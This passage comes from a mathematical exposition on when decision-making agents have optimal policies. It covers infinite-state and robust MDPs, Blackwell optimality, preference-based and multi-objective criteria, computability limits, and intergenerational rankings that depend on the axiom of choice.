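In this example the agent can work out its next number from the step number. In 1979 Theodore Hill asked whether the current state and the step number are always enough for ε-optimal policies when the goal is to visit a set of states infinitely often. Kiefer and colleagues proved that they are not always enough, but that one extra bit of memory is. In their counterexample, the agent passes through an endless series of ever larger trees, and looking for a goal state in a tree is risky. Under a good policy, the agent looks for one goal state in each tree. Once it finds one, it sets the bit and avoids further risk until the next tree.

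An agent may also have a best policy that requires infinite memory. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a ladder that the agent climbs repeatedly, each time starting at the bottom and leaving at a rung of its choice. On the way back to the bottom, it hits a trap with a probability that is lower the higher it climbed, say 1/2^i from rung i. The trap doesn't end the game. The agent wins if it leaves the ladder infinitely often but hits the trap only finitely often.

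If the agent leaves at rung i in round i, the expected number of times it hits the trap is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. So with probability 1, it hits the trap only finitely many times and wins. An agent with finite memory has only finitely many ways to play a round, so if it keeps leaving the ladder, its risk per round never falls below some positive minimum, and it hits the trap infinitely often. It also loses if it climbs forever in some round, so every finite-memory policy wins with probability 0.

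*Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) completes the classification. The table shows what information is always enough, and in general necessary, when a state can have infinitely many successors. Randomising doesn't reduce any of these requirements.

| Goal | For an ε-optimal policy | For a best policy, if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | current state | current state |
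| Never enter a forbidden state | current state and step number | current state |
| Visit a target infinitely often | current state, step number and one bit | current state |
| Goals like the one with the trap | current state, step number and one bit | current state, step number and one bit |

If every state has finitely many successors, the agent doesn't need the step number to avoid forbidden states. The rows that require the extra bit stay the same.

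### Eating a cake forever

In 1967, the economist David Gale discussed a cake-eating problem in which the criterion determines whether an optimal policy exists. An agent has one cake, which never spoils, and infinitely many periods to eat it in. Eating an amount c in a period gives utility √c. The state is the amount of cake left, which can be any number from 0 to 1, so the table of guarantees above doesn't cover this problem.

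If the agent spreads the cake evenly over n periods, its total utility is n × √(1/n) = √n. Four periods give 2, a hundred give 10 and ten thousand give 100. So there is no best plan among those that finish the cake.

Some plans that never finish the cake have infinite total utility. For example, the agent could eat half of it over the first 2 periods, a quarter over the next 4, an eighth over the next 8 and so on. In the kth block it eats 1/4^k in each of 2^k periods, which gives a utility of 2^k × 1/2^k = 1 per block. If we allow infinite totals, this plan is best under the total-reward criterion, tied with every other plan whose total is infinite.

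Overtaking distinguishes between these plans, but under it no plan is best or even maximal. A plan can't give every period the same positive amount, because the cake would run out. So unless the agent never eats, two of the periods must get different amounts. Eating the average of those two amounts in each of the two periods would give the agent more utility, because √c rises more and more slowly as c grows. The other periods stay the same, so from the later of the two periods onwards, the new plan's total utility is higher by a fixed amount.

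For example, the plan with blocks gives 1/4 of the cake to period 2 and 1/16 to period 3, for a combined utility of 0.75. Giving 5/32 to each raises this to about 0.79. The agent can always make another such improvement. If it never eats, any other plan is better.

Under the average criterion, every plan is best, including eating nothing. The utility from the first N periods is at most √N, so the average is at most 1/√N, which tends to 0. With discount factor g, the only best plan is to eat a share 1 − g² of the remaining cake in each period, which is 19% at g = 0.9. As g approaches 1, this share shrinks to 0 and the best plans converge to never eating.

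### When overtaking gives no answer

Overtaking can leave an agent without a best policy even in a tiny MDP. Suppose an agent makes one choice at the start, between these two streams of rewards:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Running total of A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Stream B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Running total of B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

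Three states are enough to produce both streams: a starting state, a state that gives a reward of 2, and a state that gives a reward of 0, with the last two alternating forever. A is ahead by 1 after every odd step, and B is ahead by 1 after every even step. Neither is at least as good as the other, so both are maximal but neither is best. Choosing between them at random doesn't produce a best option either, because lotteries with different probabilities also alternate in which one is ahead.

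*Optimal choice for finite and infinite horizons* (2012) studies this problem for finite-state MDPs. It distinguishes two senses in which one policy can be favoured as the horizon grows, and compares the resulting notions of optimality with the overtaking criterion.

Under the average criterion the two streams tie at 1. With discounting, A is worth g(1 − g)/(1 + g) more than B. This difference is about 0.05 at g = 0.9 and shrinks to 0 as g approaches 1, but it is positive for every g, so choosing A is Blackwell optimal.

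### Blackwell optimality

The average criterion gives no weight to rewards in any finite period. Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that this is a problem in fields such as medicine, where doctors care about a patient's condition during treatment as well as the long-term outcome. Blackwell optimality accounts for both, because a Blackwell-optimal policy must be best for actual discount factors below 1. In a finite MDP, a Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest average reward, but the converse is not always true.

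The agent that can work or train has a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is to train immediately. With discount factor g, working forever is worth 1/(1 − g) and training immediately is worth 2g/(1 − g), so training is better when g is above 1/2 and worse when g is below it.

Blackwell's theorem extends this to every finite MDP. For each discount factor g, at least one of the finitely many stationary deterministic policies is best. The value of each policy is a ratio of two polynomials in g, so the values of any two policies are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of g. There is therefore a last point below 1 at which the values of two policies cross, and a policy that is best just after this point stays best all the way to 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the resulting split of the discount factors into finitely many intervals,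 each with its own best stationary policy.

If we know where the last interval starts, we can find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving a single discounted problem with g in that interval. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) gives bounds on how close to 1 the discount factor must be. It also covers two-player games. Fixing one player's policy turns such a game into an MDP for the other, and a discount factor that exceeds the thresholds of all these MDPs also exceeds the game's threshold.

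With infinitely many states, there may be no last interval. In the discounted button problem, the best step at which to press the button grows without limit as g approaches 1. No single policy stays optimal for all g close enough to 1, so none is Blackwell optimal.

The same happens on the ladder where the agent can stay and later climb. For a given g, the agent does best to climb to the first rung at or above 1/√(1 − g) and stay there forever. Staying i steps on each rung i is optimal under the average criterion, but no policy is Blackwell-optimal.

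In a more extreme example by Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin, even approximate Blackwell optimality is impossible. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* describes the example as an MDP with countably many states, finitely many actions and deterministic transitions. The best average over n steps converges as n grows, and the best discounted value converges as g approaches 1, but the limits differ. For small enough ε, no policy stays within ε of the best discounted value for all g close to 1.

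Some results for finite state spaces also hold for infinite ones under extra conditions. In the late 1970s, for example, Kadota extended several undiscounted results to countably many states under the Doeblin condition. This condition roughly requires the process to keep returning to a limited part of the state space under every stationary policy.

### Robust decision processes

In a robust MDP, the agent knows only a set of possible transition probabilities, and it judges each policy by its worst case over that set, as if an adversary picked the probabilities. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that a robust MDP may have no optimal policy even with finitely many states and actions.

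The result depends on whether the adversary can pick the probabilities for each action separately ("sa-rectangular" uncertainty) or must pick them together for all the actions in a state ("s-rectangular" uncertainty). The results in the table hold if the sets of possible probabilities are compact and, for the second row, also convex.

| Adversary picks probabilities | Discounted | Average | Blackwell |
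|---|---|---|---|
| separately for each action | best policy exists | best policy exists | may have none |
| jointly for the actions in a state | best policy exists, but may have to randomise | may have none | may have none |

The average criterion fails in the following example with three states. The agent starts in a state with reward 0. Its goal is to reach a good state, where it receives reward 1 per step forever, and avoid a bad one, where it receives 0 forever. The adversary fixes a number p from 0 to 1. If the agent leaves, it goes to the good state with probability p and to the bad state otherwise. If it waits, it goes to the good state with probability 1 − p and otherwise stays put.

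Suppose the agent leaves with probability ε > 0 at each step. It ends up in the bad state with probability

ε(1 − p)/(1 − p + εp),

which is at most ε, so its worst-case average is at least 1 − ε. But if the agent never leaves, the adversary can choose p = 1, and it waits forever and gets 0. The agent should make ε as small as possible without making it 0, so it has no best policy. Using the history doesn't help either, because any policy that might leave at some step risks the bad state when p is strictly between 0 and 1.

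Even when a best policy exists, it may have to depend on the step number. Grand-Clément and colleagues adapt a game known as the Big Match. The adversary again fixes p. At each step that the agent continues, it gets a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Stopping ends the game, and the agent then gets 1 forever with probability 1 − p and 0 forever otherwise.

No stationary policy guarantees an average above 0. The adversary can hold the average to 0 by choosing p = 0 if the policy never stops, and p = 1 if it stops with positive probability at each step. But the agent can toss a fair coin at the first step, stop on heads, and otherwise continue forever. Its average is then (1 − p)/2 + p/2 = 1/2 for every p. No policy can guarantee more, because none averages more than 1/2 when p = 1/2.

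If the adversary picks probabilities separately for each action, the agent has a best stationary deterministic policy under the average criterion, but the adversary may have no best reply. Suppose the adversary chooses the probability α of leaving the starting state at each step, and can send up to a share 1 − α of the departures to a state that pays −1 forever, while the rest go to a state that pays 0. For α > 0, the adversary can push the agent's average reward down to −(1 − α), so smaller positive values of α are worse for the agent. But at α = 0, the process never leaves the starting state and the average is 0. This is a version of the delayed button in which the adversary has infinitely many actions but there are only three states.

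A variant of this example has no Blackwell-optimal policy. The agent now has two actions in the starting state, each with its own set of possible probabilities, and the boundaries of the two sets cross infinitely often near α = 0. As g approaches 1, the worst-case α moves towards 0 and passes these crossings. The better action changes at each crossing, so neither stays best. This can't happen in an ordinary finite MDP, because the values are ratios of polynomials and cross only finitely often.

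Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, with this kind of uncertainty, some stationary deterministic policy is still ε-Blackwell optimal for every ε > 0. This means that, if we multiply discounted values by 1 − g to keep them bounded, the policy's value is within ε of the best possible for all g close enough to 1. How close g has to be depends on ε. The policy that stays i steps on each rung i of the ladder has the same property.

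They also prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists if the sets of possible probabilities are "definable", meaning that simple enough functions describe them. This condition rules out boundaries that cross infinitely often. Virtually all the separate-action sets that people use in practice meet it, including the set of all distributions within a fixed distance of an estimate.

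## Checking preferences that are not sums of rewards

In the previous section, we ranked policies by the rewards they earn, but many agents learn from comparisons instead. To fine-tune a language model, for example, developers show people two replies and ask which is better. Theorists usually assume that a hidden reward function generates the answers. If there is no such function, the theorems about discounted and average reward don't apply, and we have to check directly whether any policy is optimal under the preference.

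### Comparisons without a reward function

Suppose three users rank three replies from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each user's ranking fits a reward function, but no reward function can match the majority's preferences, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

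Even a complete and transitive preference may have no reward function once the agent compares lotteries. Colaço Carr and colleagues use a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to determine when one exists. They consider preferences over probability distributions on trajectories, which are histories that run to a fixed last step. A reward function expresses such a preference if the agent ranks distributions by expected total reward. One exists exactly when the preference is complete and transitive and meets two further conditions:

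- **Independence.** As before, mixing two options with the same third option never changes how they rank.
- **Interpolation.** If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent can have a best policy without meeting either of these conditions. But it needs more than completeness and transitivity, at least if its policy has to be best at every stage.

### Best at the start, or after every history

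A policy can be best from the start without being best after every attainable history. Colaço Carr and colleagues use the second, stricter standard. A history is attainable if it has positive probability under some policy.

If the agent maximises expected total reward over finitely many steps, a policy that is best from the start can be adjusted to meet this stricter requirement. It must continue as well as possible after every history it can reach, because a better continuation would raise the expected total. It may choose badly after histories it cannot reach, but we can correct those choices without changing its value at the start.

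Without a reward function, the best action at a later step can depend on whether we judge it from the start or from the history reached by then. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove this using an example with two actions and two steps. We can picture it as a light that starts green. The agent presses a button or waits. The light then shows green or red with equal probability, whatever the agent did, and the agent again presses or waits.

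The agent gives each distribution over trajectories a score. If every trajectory in the distribution begins with "green, wait, green", the score is the expected number of presses. Otherwise, it is minus the expected number of presses.

At the start, no policy can guarantee that the light will be green at step 2, so every press counts against the agent, and the best policy is never to press. After "green, wait, green", every remaining trajectory begins that way, so it is best to press.

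| Policy | Score at the start | Score after "green, wait, green" |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then press if the light is green | −0.5 | 1 |

Randomising doesn't help. If the agent waits and then presses with probability p when the light is green, its score is −p/2 evaluated from the start and p evaluated after the green light. The first score is highest at p = 0 and the second at p = 1, so no policy is best after every history.

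This preference is inconsistent over time, because the best policy at the start conflicts with the best policy after the green light. It is still complete and transitive, since it comes from a score. Adding an upper bound for some chain of policies would help with the delayed button but not here, where a best policy already exists at both times.

### A condition that prevents the conflict

After the green light, the agent prefers pressing to waiting. At the start, each of these continuations is only half of a lottery, and the other half consists of trajectories in which the light turns red. Including those trajectories reverses the agent's preference.

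Colaço Carr and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call consistency. If A is at least as good as B, then a mixture of A and any C must be at least as good as a mixture of B and C in the same proportions. This is one direction of the independence axiom, and it means that mixing can turn a strict preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

Their main theorem is that if the preference over distributions on attainable trajectories is complete, transitive and consistent, some deterministic policy is best after every attainable history. We can build this policy backwards. After each history with one action left, we compare the available actions and pick one that is at least as good as the rest. We then move back one step at a time to the first step, keeping the later choices fixed and picking a best action after each history.

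The resulting policy P is best for the following reason. Suppose P is best after every history of length t + 1, and take any history h of length t. After h, a rival policy Q produces a mixture of distributions, one for each possible next action and observation. We replace these one at a time with the distributions that P would produce. By consistency, no replacement makes the mixture worse. The result is a mixture of plans of the form "take action a, then follow P". By consistency again, it is no better than the best plan of this form, which is the one P follows. So P is at least as good as Q after h.

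The same argument gives a way to test whether any policy is optimal. If changing only the next action never improves the policy after any attainable history, it is optimal after every such history. When a reward function exists, this test amounts to checking the Bellman equation.

The theorem assumes a finite horizon and finite sets of actions and observations. The proof works by induction from the last step, which an infinite-horizon agent does not have. The agent with the delayed button ranks lotteries by expected payoff, so its preference is complete, transitive and consistent, but it has no best policy. Consistency alone therefore does not guarantee a best policy when the horizon is infinite. It does not guarantee one with infinitely many actions either, because the agent that names a whole number n and gets 1 − 1/n can always do better by naming a larger number. With infinitely many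 observations, the proof would never finish, because it replaces the distributions one at a time.

Colaço Carr and colleagues also consider agents that see only a summary of their history, such as the last few observations. Under the conditions of the theorem, such an agent has a policy that is best after every attainable history exactly when, at each step, all attainable histories with the same summary share a best action.

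### Best policies that no reward function expresses

Suppose a delivery robot prefers the policy with the lower probability of an accident, and compares the expected number of parcels delivered only to break ties. This preference is complete, transitive and consistent, so with a finite horizon the robot has a policy that is best after every history.

No reward function expresses this preference, because the preference violates interpolation. Delivering two parcels safely is better than delivering one safely, which is better than an accident. Interpolation therefore requires some mixture of two safe deliveries and an accident to be exactly as good as one safe delivery. But any mixture with a positive probability of an accident is worse than one safe delivery. If the probability is zero, the robot delivers two parcels safely, which is better than delivering one.

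Another example from Colaço Carr and colleagues also violates independence. The agent ranks every lottery with some probability of disaster below every lottery without any. It ranks the risky lotteries by the probability of disaster alone, and the others by expected utility. If it prefers one safe outcome to another and we mix each with the same probability of disaster, it is indifferent between the mixtures. Its preference is still consistent because mixing never reverses it, so the agent has a best policy over a finite horizon.

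### Cyclic preferences over an infinite horizon

The majority preference of the three users is cyclic, so the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that follows it. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) proves an existence result for infinite-horizon agents with such preferences. It replaces the rewards in a finite Markov decision process with a preference margin and calls the resulting model a Markov decision contest.

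The margin M(z, z′) measures how strongly the user prefers state-action pair z to pair z′. Swapping the two changes its sign, so M(z′, z) = −M(z, z′). For a group of users, the margin can be the fraction that prefers z minus the fraction that prefers z′. In the example with three replies, the margin is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 for A over B, B over C, and C over A.

A reward function r gives the margin r(z) − r(z′), so any ordinary Markov decision process is also a contest. Margins that come from rewards always add up to 0 around a cycle, but the three replies' margins add up to 1, so no reward function produces them.

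To compare policies, we need their occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure x gives, for each state-action pair, the long-run share of steps that the agent spends on it. If we draw one pair at random from the measure of policy P and another from that of policy Q, the expected margin is

M̄(P, Q) = Σ x_P(z) x_Q(z′) M(z, z′),

where the sum runs over all z and z′. A policy is optimal if this margin is at least 0 against every rival. The comparison covers only policies whose long-run shares settle down, which excludes some policies that alternate between ever longer phases.

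Suppose the agent chooses rock, paper or scissors at every step, and the winning action has a margin of 1 over the losing one. Always choosing the same action loses to always choosing the action that beats it. As with the stamp collector's lottery, the agent can solve this by choosing at random with equal probabilities. This policy has a margin of 0 against every other policy, so it is optimal.

A policy that repeats rock, paper, scissors in a fixed order is also optimal, since its long-run shares are still 1/3 each. A human opponent would soon learn to beat it, but the criterion compares random snapshots of two policies, not their results in a match.

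The optimal shares also depend on the sizes of the margins. If rock beats scissors by 2 and the other margins stay at 1, the shares are 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/4 scissors. Against rock, for example, the gain from paper (1/2 × 1) cancels the loss from scissors (1/4 × 2).

Colaço Carr and colleagues tested a similar preference on a simulated two-legged walker. In their task, walking high beats walking fast, which beats walking stably, which beats walking high. The optimal policy spends a third of its time on each. As their learning algorithm got closer to the optimum, the walker divided its time more evenly.

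### Why a policy that never loses exists

In an occupancy measure, the share of steps that the agent spends in each state equals the share of steps on which it enters that state. These conditions are linear equations, and with finitely many states and actions, their solutions form a compact convex set X in a finite-dimensional space. For this comparison, each infinite-horizon policy, however complicated, reduces to a finite list of shares. The theorem of Bueno and colleagues therefore applies to X.

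Colaço Carr and colleagues use a game instead. Two players each choose a point in X, and player 2 pays player 1 the margin of player 1's point over player 2's. Let v be the most that player 1 can guarantee. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v is also the lowest gain to which player 2 can hold player 1. The game is symmetric, so the most that player 2 can guarantee is also v, which means that the lowest gain to which player 2 can hold player 1 is −v. Therefore v = −v, so v = 0, and some point in X has a margin of at least 0 over every other point.

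We can turn this point into a policy by having the agent choose each action in a state with probability proportional to that action's share of the time. If x gives a share of 0.1 to pressing in some state and 0.3 to waiting there, the agent presses with probability 1/4 in that state. So some stationary randomised policy is optimal, even compared with policies that use the whole history. Colaço Carr and colleagues also show that a linear program finds such a policy in time polynomial in the number of state-action pairs.

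The result assumes that the environment is unichain, meaning that under every stationary deterministic policy, the process keeps returning to only one group of states, though it may pass through others first. The long-run shares of a stationary policy then don't depend on where the agent starts.

The following example shows what can go wrong without this property. Suppose there are three rooms, one each for rock, paper and scissors, and the agent starts in the rock room. At each step it can stay, which counts as choosing that room's action, or walk to another room. Walking loses to all three actions by 1. The environment is not unichain, because an agent that always stays will remain forever in whichever of the three rooms it is in.

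A policy is unbeaten exactly when the agent's long-run share of time is a third staying in each room and 0 walking. No stationary policy achieves this, because to keep visiting all three rooms, the agent must have a positive probability of leaving at every step it is in a room, so it spends a positive share of its time walking. Making these probabilities smaller reduces the walking, but if they are all 0, the agent never leaves the rock room. An agent that uses the step number can stay one step in each room, then two steps in each, then three, and so on. This policy is optimal because the share of time spent walking tends to 0 and the rest is split equally between the rooms.

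One way to make an environment unichain is to give every state a small probability of returning the agent to the start.

### What "optimal" means when preferences are cyclic

An optimal policy in a contest is at least as good as every policy it is compared with. This is also our definition of a best policy, but it guarantees less when preferences are not transitive.

In a transitive order, any policy that ties with a best policy is also best, and a best policy is strictly better than every policy that isn't best. Both properties fail in rock-paper-scissors. The equal mixture ties with every policy, including always choosing rock, which loses to always choosing paper.

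An agent also can't rely on improvements to reach an optimal policy. If it keeps switching to whichever action beats its current one, it cycles like the stamp collector and never reaches the equal mixture. If it had to choose one action and repeat it forever, it would have no optimal policy.

### Several objectives

In a multi-objective Markov decision process, each step gives several rewards, one for each objective. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent discounts all the rewards. If the agent considers one policy at least as good as another only when its expected return is at least as high on every objective, there is always a maximal policy. We can find one by giving each objective a positive weight and solving the ordinary decision process whose reward is the weighted sum. No policy can be strictly better than the solution, because a strictly better policy would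 have a higher weighted sum. A best policy exists only if one policy maximises every objective at once.

Many algorithms assume that a utility function u combines an agent's objectives into one number. In *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Rodriguez-Soto (2026) asks when such an agent has a best policy. The answer depends on how the agent applies u. A commuter who makes the same trip every day may care about average travel time, and can apply u to the expected returns. A patient who can try only one treatment should apply u to each possible outcome and then take the expectation.

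If the agent applies u to expected returns, it may have no best policy even when u increases with every objective. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that

u(x, y) = x/2 + y, plus 1 if x > 0.

If the agent chooses (1, 0) with probability p, its expected return is (p, 1 − p), and its utility is 2 − p/2 for any p above 0. So p = 0.5 gives 1.75 and p = 0.01 gives 1.995, but p = 0 gives only 1. A smaller positive p is always better, and there is no smallest one, so no policy is maximal. Without the utility function, every p would give a maximal policy, so this is another case in which completing a preference removes every maximal policy.

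Rodriguez-Soto proves that this cannot happen when u is continuous. The possible expected returns from any given state form a polytope, which is compact and whose corners are the returns of stationary deterministic policies. A continuous u therefore has a maximum on this set, and some stationary policy attains it, though that policy may have to randomise.

In finite models, a lexicographic preference such as the delivery robot's always has a maximal policy, because the policies that maximise the first objective also have a compact set of expected returns, so one of them does best on the second objective. The paper instead says that such a preference always has a maximal policy because it is a total order. That is not enough, since the utility in the example with p also ranks all the possible expected returns without ties and has no maximum.

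Applying u to each outcome can recreate the delayed button even with discounting. In an example from Rodriguez-Soto, an agent with a discount factor of 0.1 chooses between the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1000) at every step. Its utility is the sum of the two discounted totals if both are positive, and slightly below 0 otherwise. It therefore has to choose (1, 0) at least once, but loses less by doing so later:

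| Only step at which the agent chooses (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 112.1 | 1,011.2 | 1,101.1 | −0.0009 |

The supremum is about 1,111.1, and no policy attains it. Discounting makes the returns continuous, but the utility drops when the total for the first objective reaches 0.

### Remembering past rewards

For a continuous utility applied to each outcome, Rodriguez-Soto concludes that a stationary policy is again best from any given state. The proof assumes without proof that stationary policies can produce every return that other policies can, but the conclusion fails even where that assumption holds.

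Suppose a coin toss decides which of two children gets an apple, and the agent then gives a second apple to either child. Its utility is the number of apples that the child with fewer apples has. The state doesn't record who got the first apple. An agent that remembers who got it can always give the second apple to the other child, for a utility of 1. A stationary policy can't depend on the coin toss, so both children end up with an apple only half the time, and the expected utility is 1/2. With discounting, both figures shrink by the same factor.

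A best policy still exists here, but it needs memory. With finitely many possible rewards, a continuous utility of discounted returns is also a continuous function of the history, so Wyeth and Hutter's existence result guarantees a best policy that may depend on the whole history.

Forgetting past rewards can also create a conflict between states. In another example from Rodriguez-Soto, the utility is x² + y². The first step gives (1, 0), and the agent then chooses between (0, 6) and (4, 4).

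| Choice | Utility from the first state | Utility from the second state |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 6) | 1² + 6² = 37 | 0² + 6² = 36 |
| (4, 4) | 5² + 4² = 41 | 4² + 4² = 32 |

The agent prefers (4, 4) from the first state and (0, 6) from the second, so no stationary policy is best from both, even though the utility is smooth and increasing. This happens because the calculation from the second state leaves out the reward the agent already has. Colaço Carr and colleagues compare complete trajectories, including the past, so in their framework this agent would choose (4, 4) from both states.

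Rodriguez-Soto shows that the conflict can't arise if the agent applies u to expected returns and u is an increasing function of a weighted sum, such as e^(2x + y). Maximising this utility is the same as maximising 2x + y, so the agent can solve an ordinary decision process, and one stationary deterministic policy is best from every state. If the agent applies u to each outcome, the guarantee holds only when u is a weighted sum plus a constant. With other increasing functions of a weighted sum, an agent may accept a gamble when it counts the 10 it has already earned and refuse the same gamble when it doesn't.

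### Partially ordered returns

The returns in the apple example are pairs of numbers, and (2, 0) is neither better nor worse than (0, 2). Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, allow such partially ordered returns and ask when a version of the Bellman equation still holds. They give three conditions:

- The next state depends on the history only through a summary that the agent can update at every step.
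- An associative operation, such as addition, combines the returns from single steps into the return of the whole trajectory.
- The rule that turns a distribution of returns into a number must work in stages, and the value of the remaining steps must be enough to work out how they combine with a return already received.

Expected total reward meets all three conditions, but the utility in the apple example fails the last. Taken alone, giving an apple to either child has a value of 0, because the other child has none. If the left child already has an apple, giving the next one to the left child still has a value of 0, but giving it to the right child has a value of 1. The agent therefore can't work backwards using only the value of the remaining step. Rosas and colleagues suggest adding information to the state when a condition fails. In this example, recording who got the first apple and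 rewarding the agent for any increase in the smaller share is enough.

The returns may be partially ordered, but the final step turns each policy's distribution of returns into a real number. The agent's preference over policies is therefore complete, and the checks for numerical utilities apply.

The recurrence also doesn't prove that a best policy exists. Rosas and colleagues derive the equation for optimal values on the assumption that some policy attains them. In the delayed button problem, no policy does, but the supremum still satisfies the equation. Before the first press, the supremum V(t) is 1 at every step, and

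V(t) = max(1 − 1/t, V(t + 1)).

Waiting achieves the maximum on the right-hand side at every step, so an agent that follows the equation never presses the button.

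## Whether a best policy can be defined and computed

A proof that an agent has a best policy may not show what that policy is. Even a policy we can define exactly may be impossible to compute.

Suppose an agent sees the number of a computer program and guesses whether its output is 0 or 1. The environment then runs the program. If the program halts after k steps with the output the agent guessed, the agent gets a reward of 1 at that step. Otherwise it gets nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a correct guess is worth 0.9^k.

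The policy that guesses 1 if the program halts with output 1, and 0 otherwise, is a best policy. But no program computes a best policy. Suppose program P did. A standard technique lets a program refer to its own number, so we could write a program D that runs P on D's number and outputs the opposite of P's guess. D halts, so the only best guess is its actual output, and P guesses wrong.

A program can still come close to the best policy. If the agent runs the program it sees for 43 steps and guesses 0 when that program hasn't halted by then, the agent loses at most 0.9^44, which is less than 0.01.

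### What a proof by choice leaves open

In the guessing problem we can define the best policy but not compute it. When the proof that a best policy exists relies on the axiom of choice, we may not even have a definition of that policy.

Suppose a wheel stops at a random point x, where 0 ≤ x < 1. The agent sees x and either presses a button, which gives a reward of 1, or waits, which gives 0. Its expected reward is the probability that x lands in the set of points at which it presses.

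Some sets have no such probability, and Giuseppe Vitali constructed one in 1905. He put two points on the wheel in the same group if they are a rational fraction of a full turn apart. The axiom of choice gives a set V that contains exactly one point from each group. If V had probability p, so would every copy of V made by rotating it through a rational fraction of a full turn. There are countably many copies, they don't overlap, and together they cover the wheel, so their probabilities should add up to 1. But they add up to 0 if p is 0, and to infinity if p is positive.

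Sets like V are non-measurable. A policy that presses exactly when x is in V has no defined expected reward, so we can't compare it with other policies. The proof also doesn't determine which points V contains, so 0.3 is in some valid choices of V but not in others.

The agent at the wheel can ignore V because it does best by pressing at every point. Such sets are harder to avoid when the agent's preference itself depends on the axiom of choice.

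### Treating all steps alike

Suppose an agent doesn't care when it gets its rewards. Two conditions on its ranking of infinite reward streams then seem natural:

- **Strong Pareto.** If stream x pays at least as much as stream y at every step, and more at some step, then x is strictly better.
- **Finite anonymity.** Rearranging finitely many steps of a stream gives a stream that ties with it.

Economists study these conditions with generations in place of steps, so finite anonymity means treating generations equally. Discounting gives a complete ranking but violates finite anonymity. Overtaking meets both conditions but can't rank the two earlier alternating streams, (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …).

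Svensson's *Equity Among Generations* (1980) proves that some complete and transitive ranking meets both conditions. Greinecker and Nielsen's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction* gives a short version of the argument. Two streams belong to the same group if one is a finite rearrangement of the other. One group ranks at or above another if some stream in the first is at least as high at every step as some stream in the second.

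Two different groups can't each rank at or above the other. If they did, some stream would be at least as large at every step as a finite rearrangement of itself. The rearrangement doesn't change the total over the steps it moves, so the two streams would be identical and the groups would be the same. The groups are therefore partially ordered, and Szpilrajn's theorem extends this partial order to a total order, which gives the complete ranking of streams.

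The proof leaves open which of the two alternating streams ranks higher. No finite rearrangement changes their late steps, so neither stream's group ranks above the other's until Szpilrajn's theorem is used to extend the ordering, and the extension can rank either group higher.

A complete ranking of this kind doesn't guarantee a best policy. In the delayed button problem, pressing at step t gives a stream with 1 − 1/t at step t and 0 elsewhere. By finite anonymity, this stream ties with one that has the same amount at step t + 1 instead. Pressing at step t + 1 gives a larger amount at that step, so it is better by strong Pareto. The agent therefore has no best time to press under any ranking that meets both conditions.

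### Rankings that no formula provably defines

Zame's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007) showed that Svensson's use of the axiom of choice is unavoidable. The result needs only a weaker condition, **weak Pareto**, which says that stream x is better than stream y if x gives a higher reward at every step. If rewards can be any numbers from 0 to 1, no complete and transitive ranking that satisfies weak Pareto and finite anonymity is measurable. This means that if we draw two streams at random, no probability can be assigned to the event that the first is at least as good as the second.

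The proof is simplest when every reward is 0 or 1 and the ranking satisfies strong Pareto. Suppose the ranking is measurable and two streams are generated by tossing fair coins. Rearranging finitely many steps of either stream never affects how they compare. A theorem of Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage then implies that the probability that the first stream ranks above the second is 0 or 1. The second is equally likely to rank above the first, and both can't happen, so the probability is 0. Two random streams therefore tie with probability 1, so some fixed stream z ties with almost every other stream.

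Suppose the first reward of every stream is switched from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. By strong Pareto, each stream is strictly better or worse than its switched version, so if a stream ties with z, its switched version does not. But switching the result of one fair coin toss doesn't affect any probabilities, so almost every switched stream must tie with z too, which is a contradiction. For rewards between 0 and 1, Zame raises every reward slightly instead of switching one.

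Two further theorems follow:

- The standard axioms of set theory without choice, plus dependent choice, neither prove nor refute that such a ranking exists. Robert Solovay described a model in 1970 in which these axioms hold and every set of real numbers is measurable, so it contains no such ranking.
- Even with the full axiom of choice, we can't prove of any definable ranking that it meets the conditions. A ranking is definable if a formula of set theory picks out the pairs in which one stream is at least as good as the other. The formula may mention a particular real number and particular ordinals.

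The second theorem doesn't rule out a formula that defines such a ranking. One exists in the model that Gödel used to show that the axiom of choice is consistent with the other axioms, but the usual axioms aren't enough to prove that the formula works. This doesn't help anyone building an agent, because any ranking that a program can compute, or approach through successive corrections, is measurable, and by Zame's first result a measurable ranking can't meet the conditions.

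Zame's paper also wrongly claims that every such ranking leaves almost all pairs of streams tied, in the sense of outer measure. Greinecker and Nielsen construct a ranking in which two streams tie only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other, so it strictly ranks two random streams with probability 1. Zame's argument fails because it combines two sets in a way that is valid only if they are measurable. The theorems above still hold because their proofs apply that step only to measurable sets.

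### A second kind of irregular set

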